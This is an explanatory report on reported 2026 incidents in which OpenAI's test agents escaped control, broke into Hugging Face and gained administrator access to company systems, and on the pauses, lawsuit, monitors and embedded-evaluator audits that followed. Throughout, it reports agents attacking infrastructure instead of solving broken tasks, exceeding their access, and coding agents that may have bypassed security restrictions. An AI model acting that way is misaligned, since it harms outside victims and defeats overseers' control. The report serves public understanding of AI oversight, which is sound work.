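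According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, and the count depends on how hard OpenAI searched. Since July it has reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. A developer that had never done such a review would have fewer cases to report but might be no safer. King and Lenox faced the same difficulty with chemical plants, since the firms that reported their emissions most carefully could look the dirtiest.

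The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI published more information than before in blog posts but refused to give the details to the official who could use them against it.

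California wants court orders against the practices it calls unfair, the return of money and profits gained through them, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties could turn out to be tiny. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, for each of the two OpenAI entities that the state names, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could reach a much larger sum by counting differently, for example by treating every misleading statement as a violation. But a court order would probably worry OpenAI more, because it could give a judge a say in how the company tests its models, which OpenAI now decides alone.

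OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the big developers had found, CBS News reports. The company pointed to its technical report, the outside report it had commissioned, its new safeguards and its disclosure framework, and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that doesn't rebut the charge that OpenAI kept testing after its own staff had seen agents get out. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

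The lawsuit could make developers less open. OpenAI gave the state the figure of 80, and the state used it in its complaint. Another company's lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to count. Courts can limit this effect by treating concealment more harshly than promptly reported incidents. California's complaint gives a judge the chance to do so because it emphasizes what OpenAI withheld.

### Shock, liability or outside pressure

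Official action aimed at OpenAI can't have caused its first response, though the company must have expected some, and that expectation may have influenced it. OpenAI restricted its riskiest work by 21 July, about five weeks before Alabama's subpoena and nearly four months before California sued. It had also announced the August pause and restarted its largest run before either senator began asking questions. The FTC's inquiry may have started earlier, but it covered the whole industry and was not yet public.

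The shock of the event is enough to explain that response. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems, and almost any company would stop work to deal with an intruder there. Liability is another possible motive. Blumenthal wrote that breaking into other firms "could be considered a federal crime", and Hugging Face could have sued. It's impossible to separate these motives by timing, because both arose when OpenAI learned what its agents had done. OpenAI says it paused in August to fulfil an existing commitment to slow down or stop when it can't make a system safe enough. That may be true, but a company would probably say the same if it were mainly afraid of lawsuits.

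In May and June, OpenAI staff knew that agents were reaching the internet and writing on someone else's website. They cut off some of the access, but did not pause training or tell the public. OpenAI did both after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the July attack. This suggests that having an outside victim who could speak mattered a great deal. The comparison is imperfect because the July attack was also much more serious than anything before it.

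OpenAI's second pause followed an escape on 20 September that was, by the company's account, limited and quickly contained. The escape resembled lapses that had not stopped work in the spring, but this time OpenAI stopped training its best models altogether. It may have learned from what happened in July how quickly a small escape can grow. By September it also knew that senators, state attorneys general and reporters would ask what it had done. Both probably influenced the decision, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

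Anthropic is the closest available comparison to OpenAI. On 19 August Axios reported Anthropic's view that its safety guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By 31 August Anthropic was saying that it too had paused riskier training for several weeks and halted outside cyber tests. It was under less public pressure than OpenAI, so its pause suggests that the incidents themselves would have led a developer to stop some work even without a subpoena. But Anthropic also faced some outside pressure, because it had three break-ins of its own to answer for and had seen what happened to OpenAI.

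The link between outside pressure and OpenAI's actions is clearest for disclosure. OpenAI had known about the wiki since June, promised disclosure rules the day after outsiders exposed it, and published them 11 days later. It had no comparable technical emergency that week. The researchers had evidence that OpenAI could not deny, though they had no power to punish it.

### Real measures, late and mostly self-judged

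The steps OpenAI took besides pausing also suggest that it made a serious effort. It now expects staff who receive a severe alert to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is changing its training to reward models for stopping when a task is broken or impossible, which addresses one cause of the July attack. During the September pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its systems. They escaped by several previously unknown routes, which OpenAI closed before it resumed. If OpenAI had only wanted to look careful, it would have had little reason to search so hard for its own weaknesses or to publish the results.

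OpenAI also calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this result may overstate how well the monitors would detect the next attack, which will probably look different.

Critics can point out that in July OpenAI already had much of the protection it needed. In later tests, putting ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls around the model reduced its tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company had left these protections off in the original tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It was also monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not those tests. Extending the safeguards to them would have taken much less effort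 than dealing with what followed.

OpenAI's framework may have required more protection. In the February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said that certain safeguards applied only if a model could also work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) points out that the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked alone for days, so they seem to meet that condition. If so, OpenAI broke its safety policy months after telling critics that they had misread the policy.

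OpenAI also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough, and it has already been wrong once. It restarted its largest run on 28 August after adding new security requirements, and 23 days later another model got out. The agents it then used to test its defences reached the live internet. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the restart might have found the same weaknesses in August, though METR and Redwood could miss things too.

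However, there are also signs that OpenAI has cut back on safety. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) reports that in August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The report is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it needs better confirmation. A reorganisation also doesn't necessarily mean that less work gets done.

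The results for Astra are mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack nearby systems instead of solving the problem. OpenAI reports that, without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. In a different simulation, AISI found that Astra completed forbidden attacks more often than Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The company's monitors also examine a model's actions and internal activity. But OpenAI worked out much of what had gone wrong in July by reading the written reasoning, and Blumenthal asked why it had released a model that would make the next investigation harder.

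## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and outsiders had no way to verify that decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to change this by admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a developer and can use its internal systems. Previously, evaluators mostly tested the models developers sent them. Embedded evaluators can also read the training records and ask engineers what went wrong.

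### From an essay to a White House accord

On 12 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. He also wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

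Here one developer led another towards a stricter practice in less than a day. OpenAI had more to explain after the summer than Anthropic did, so refusing would have looked bad. But Altman's promise required nothing of OpenAI when he made it, and "employee-like" is vague because a company's employees do not all see the same things.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent reviews. The accord gives no clear instructions for carrying out the reviews, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking that auditors have full independence, broad access to models and protection from punishment by companies.

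Officials met the signatories on 3 December and set some dates, CNA reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce a process for introducing controls that stop models from getting into other systems unexpectedly.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. It "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

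A company whose committee first meets in March will therefore not have broken its commitment. The auditor may also start work a month before the standards exist, and would at first have little to audit against. Neither date determines who approves the auditor, what it may see or whether the public can read its report. Anthropic and OpenAI had already spent the autumn bargaining with evaluators over these questions.

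### Bargaining over what evaluators may publish

As late as 5 October, Reuters' sources said, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. They worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second idea could have forced METR, a partner of both companies, to split its small staff.

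The worry about secrets is reasonable. METR's *Updates* page discloses that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. However, a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, details of how a developer speeds up its research would help a rival, but would also help the public judge how soon models might become too capable for their safeguards.

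In earlier evaluations, OpenAI could limit what outside evaluators published. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose any redactions.

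According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the August report on the Hugging Face break-in, though the researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. This is useful assurance about missing facts, but less so about emphasis, which can matter a great deal when most readers see only the opening paragraphs.

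Both companies disputed Reuters' account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only confidential information removed, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

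Anthropic's position seems to have changed. One source told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed by 8 October. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Reuters published its investigation the same week, too late to explain a change by 8 October, although its reporters may already have been asking questions. Amodei's essay probably mattered too, because any leak about editorial control would have shown his company's lawyers contradicting what he had published.

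### METR's staff at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

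UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. This could be more useful than the laptops, because a newcomer with access to everything still has to know what to look for, and usually the people who did the work know that best.

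METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is creating three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. In the second they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public.
3. In the third they also get employee-like access.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has also brought in Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. Amodei's phrase "without editorial control" applies in full to one evaluator but not yet to SecureBio, whose subject is among the most dangerous. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the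 current review.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, the same day California sued the company. The timing may well be a coincidence, since four contracts take a while to negotiate. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord.

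Apollo has the most detailed assignment. It is sending six people for four months to examine whether a model could secretly work against its developer's intentions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes the announcements at length, lists the four claims that Apollo will check:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring such behaviour out;
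- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- a model's reasoning would give it away.

Apollo will publish two reports, including an account of the questions it could not answer.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and can choose its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second METR project, on OpenAI's monitors, has not yet been agreed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment late in training, and both sides intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like a technical partnership than an audit.

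| | METR at Anthropic | The four pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six from Apollo |
| Length | No end date reported | Apollo four months; Transluce six weeks, with about eight more planned |
| Access to systems | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, records and tools, agreed for each task; no internal Slack |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff; evaluators can ask to speak to others |
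| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | A set topic for each evaluator |
| Right to publish | No veto by Anthropic | Yes, after redactions; Transluce cannot report on internal-only models |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, which can include evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment, but has received access and tokens | The same for METR; OpenAI's general policy allows funding or subsidised computing |

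METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for assessing risks, though developers have given it access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. A year earlier, OpenAI set out its general policy on paying assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors with money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to the result.

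Apollo's rule on conversations shows how the OpenAI terms could work in practice. If an engineer mentions to Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from unverified claims and gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, but it also lets the company delay a finding that Apollo has good reason to believe, or make it less clear.

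OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four evaluators really seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about OpenAI is therefore unlikely to take it to Apollo.

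OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. Ahmad may be right about the chosen topics, because an evaluator studying one training run needs that run's records far more than the company's chat messages.

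The larger gap is in what OpenAI asked the evaluators to study. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents and survey misalignment broadly, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". As thezvi points out, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. That is one of the things outsiders would most like to know after the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and the Hugging Face tests. The pilots are useful research, but they do not meet the promise Altman made in September.

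### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October, while evaluators were negotiating their access, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's work on the break-in. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated it.

According to thezvi, the stated reason for the researchers' departure was some form of inappropriate information-sharing in an outside collaboration on safety. The researchers describe it differently and say they are worried that OpenAI is retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni recalls that in the week he left, auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised far more. He asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise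 "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly.

Both accounts could be true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule and still be right about the company's intentions, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Deciding between them would require knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. Former employees may also have grievances, although the published terms support their main complaint about access.

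Whoever was right, staff who are unsure what they may tell an outside evaluator now have more reason to say nothing. OpenAI could reassure them by publishing a clear rule on what employees can share with an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

### What a credible audit needs

In January 2026, months before either promise, Brundage and colleagues described what they thought an audit of a leading developer should involve. Auditors would verify the company's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, which would require deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole organisation, including models that only employees use, because a model that is harmless in a test can still be dangerous if the company protects it badly.

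Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about a single system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice and a baseline for all advanced developers. They recommend that the most advanced developers soon adopt level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a fuller view of the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

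The access they propose includes the insides of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect independence, they want auditors to disclose all financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company under review.

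METR's position at Anthropic has much of the breadth that level 2 calls for, although model architecture is off limits. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because they may go very deep into a training run or a set of tests, but nobody has been asked to combine the findings into a judgement of the company. Apollo must also rely on OpenAI to confirm some of what it learns from staff. These placements are unofficial, and Brundage and colleagues call their long-term proposal deliberately ambitious.

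Some of Brundage and colleagues' suggestions could ease the fight over redactions. Companies would get a structured chance to correct factual errors, but no undue influence on the conclusions. The public might read a redacted report while the board, and in some cases a regulator, received the full version. This would keep trade secrets from competitors while still showing them to some of the people who could act on them. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

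Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would benefit from more demand for audits, so there is reason to read the case for a bigger audit industry with some caution. The proposed safeguards against biased auditors are no less sensible for this, and several would make the auditors' own work more difficult.

### Doubts about the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose who examines them. In Gujarat, audits became far more honest after plants could no longer choose and pay their auditors. METR avoids part of that problem by refusing payment from developers. It doesn't need their fees, having raised about $71m in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't do this work without access, which a developer can decline to renew.

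METR's record suggests that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI could automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR judged too small and poorly framed to show much about overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR more access afterwards, but this is only one case, and a less confident company might have chosen a more lenient reviewer next time.

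Ties other than fees can also influence an evaluator's judgement. Mother Jones argues that OpenAI and the evaluators inadvertently revealed such ties by calling the work "collaborations".

Collaborating with a developer doesn't by itself make an evaluator suspect, since security testers also have to cooperate with the firms whose systems they attack. Goodfire is a more awkward case, because a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI is poorly placed to judge OpenAI in public. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5bn and that Goodfire turned the offer down, which shows some independence.

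Another weakness is the small number of evaluators. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice. Unlike the regulators that bank examiners work for, METR also can't punish the company it examines.

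A rough calculation shows what a small team can miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 1,000 internal incident reports, ten of which reveal something serious, and that the evaluators have time to read 100 chosen at random. The chance that they miss all ten is about

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If only one report is serious, the evaluators miss it 90% of the time unless an employee tells them which one to read. Six evaluators who can talk freely to staff may therefore learn more than sixty who can't, so OpenAI's limits on conversations hinder evaluators more than they appear to.

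Evaluators also use AI to get through the material, and its analysis can be unreliable. The three researchers who investigated the break-in had six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing together. Even an evaluator with perfect access would lack those methods. Evaluators are likely to develop better ones faster with real records to work on, so it is not obvious that they should wait.

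### What has come out so far

The embedded teams have published little. OpenAI's four pilots began only in November, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. METR lists three relevant reports from the autumn, but at least two, the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring and a study of Anthropic dated 5 November, came from earlier arrangements. The third, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, appeared on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded team, so METR had probably done most of that work before the announcement.

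The November study best shows what deep access can produce. METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, other internal data and staff interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated more broadly that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

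Outsiders could not have identified this acceleration from public models alone. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it becomes much clearer once the internal models are included, and that METR's team had not expected it to be so large. Staff using the best internal model also reported being about 12 times as productive, but this figure is weaker evidence than the benchmark scores because it comes from informal polls and interviews, which have some of the problems METR had criticised in May.

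Anthropic removed much of what METR found most informative. According to METR's statement on the redactions, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose where they rested on missing evidence. It conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what is speeding up AI development would give competitors a roadmap and make the danger worse. His argument has some force, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence about this risk. The terms for METR's embedded team let Anthropic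 redact less, and the team's first report on the same subject would show whether Anthropic sticks to them.

The finding matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time it reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold, but after reading her colleagues' report, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought they had.

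Whether the threshold has been crossed is arguable. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 times the old rate. On a strict reading, that is just short of the threshold, but the gap is well within the estimate's uncertainty. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

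Nobody has publicly shown that an embedded evaluator's finding delayed a release or stopped a training run, and under the terms of both arrangements the developer still makes those decisions. The clearest change from this work is smaller. OpenAI made fixes after the pilot review by METR and Redwood, which found gaps in monitoring and also found that OpenAI's coding agents might have bypassed security restrictions to act with their users' full permissions.
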